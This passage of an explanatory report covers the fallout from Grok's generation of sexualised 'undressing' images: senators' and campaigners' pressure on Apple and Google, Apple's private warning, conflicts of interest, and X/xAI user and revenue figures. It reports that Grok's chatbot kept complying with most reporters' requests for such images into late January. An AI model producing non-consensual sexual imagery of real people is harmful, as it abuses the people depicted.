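That last rule does not fit Grok neatly because xAI did not market it as a nudify app. The broader rules on sexual content were easier to apply because they cover what an app shows people, not only how its developer describes it.

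On 9 January, Senators Ron Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Edward Markey asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until X had dealt with the problem. The senators pointed out that the stores had quickly removed apps that let users report the location of immigration agents after pressure from the Trump administration. About a week later, the "Get Grok Gone" campaign delivered letters accusing Apple and Google of profiting from abusive images that their own policies banned.

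The accusation about profit has some basis. Apple and Google normally take a share of subscriptions bought through an app, so after X put the reply account's image tools behind a paywall, they would have received some of the new subscribers' money. Nobody has shown how much, and the amount was probably trivial for companies of their size.

In April, NBC News reported a letter in which Apple told the senators that it had found both the X and Grok apps in breach of its rules in January and had privately demanded better moderation. Apple accepted X's changes but rejected an update to the Grok app and warned that it might remove the app. It approved a later version.

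Apple's threat to remove Grok from the App Store is the clearest sign of commercial pressure on xAI. The threat was serious, because Grok would have lost most of its iPhone users, and it may have contributed to the January restrictions. But Apple's conditions were lenient, since Grok's chatbot was still complying with most of the Reuters reporters' requests at the end of January. Because Apple kept its warning private, outsiders also could not check whether xAI had met those conditions.

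Smaller apps fared worse, at least after someone complained. In late January the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified 55 nudify apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Apple said it had removed 28 of them, and Google said it had suspended several. A developer whose app only undresses people can't reasonably object to a ban, but Grok and X have many legitimate uses, which justifies giving xAI a chance to fix the problem first. This difference doesn't explain why the stores had allowed so many dedicated nudify apps.

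Apple and Google also had reasons for caution unrelated to their store rules. X and xAI had sued Apple in August 2025, alleging that its store favoured ChatGPT, and removing Grok would have given them another complaint to take to court. Google has owned part of SpaceX since 2015, and one of its executives, Donald Harrison, sits on SpaceX's board. Since SpaceX's merger with xAI, Google has therefore part-owned Grok's developer as well as distributing the app. There is no evidence that the stake affected Google's decisions.

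### Users and revenue

Downloads of the Grok app and traffic on X both rose in early January. That month xAI put the monthly users of X and Grok at about 600 million. SpaceX's *S-1* (2026) reported about 550 million monthly users at the end of March, of whom about 117 million used Grok's features. xAI may have counted users differently, so the lower figure doesn't prove that people left.

The revenue of SpaceX's AI segment, which combines X with xAI, gives a rough idea of the commercial effect:

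| Period | Revenue of the AI segment |
|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | $728 million |
| April to June 2025 | $737 million |
| July to December 2025 | About $870 million a quarter |
| January to March 2026 | $818 million |
| April to June 2026 | $2,561 million |

Most of these figures come from SpaceX's second-quarter report (2026). The average for late 2025 is based on subtracting the earlier part of the year from the year's total of about $3.2 billion.

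Revenue in the quarter of the scandal was 12% higher than a year earlier but about 6% below the average for the previous two quarters. Advertising usually peaks before Christmas, so a dip of that size would be normal without any scandal. If advertisers or subscribers left over the images, others made up for most of the lost revenue.

The jump in revenue in the spring had little to do with Grok. About $1.6 billion of it came from renting out computing power, including to Anthropic, a competitor, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Excluding that money, revenue was still about 30% higher than a year earlier.

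X had already been through its worst advertising losses. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) pointed out that the whole segment that includes X took in about a third less in early 2026 than Twitter alone had once made in a quarter. Advertisers who were nervous about Musk's moderation had largely had their chance to leave, so fewer remained who might leave over Grok's images.

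SpaceX does not publish separate figures for image subscriptions, so outsiders cannot tell whether xAI made money from the surge. Any income was small beside the segment's losses, which came to $1.26 billion in the second quarter even with the computing contracts. xAI depended much more on investors' belief in its growth, which rising traffic can strengthen even if it brings in little cash.

In its share sale filing, SpaceX warned investors about lawsuits over Grok's images but also promoted the chatbot's "minimally censored responses". This suggests that the company still saw a loosely restricted chatbot as an attraction.
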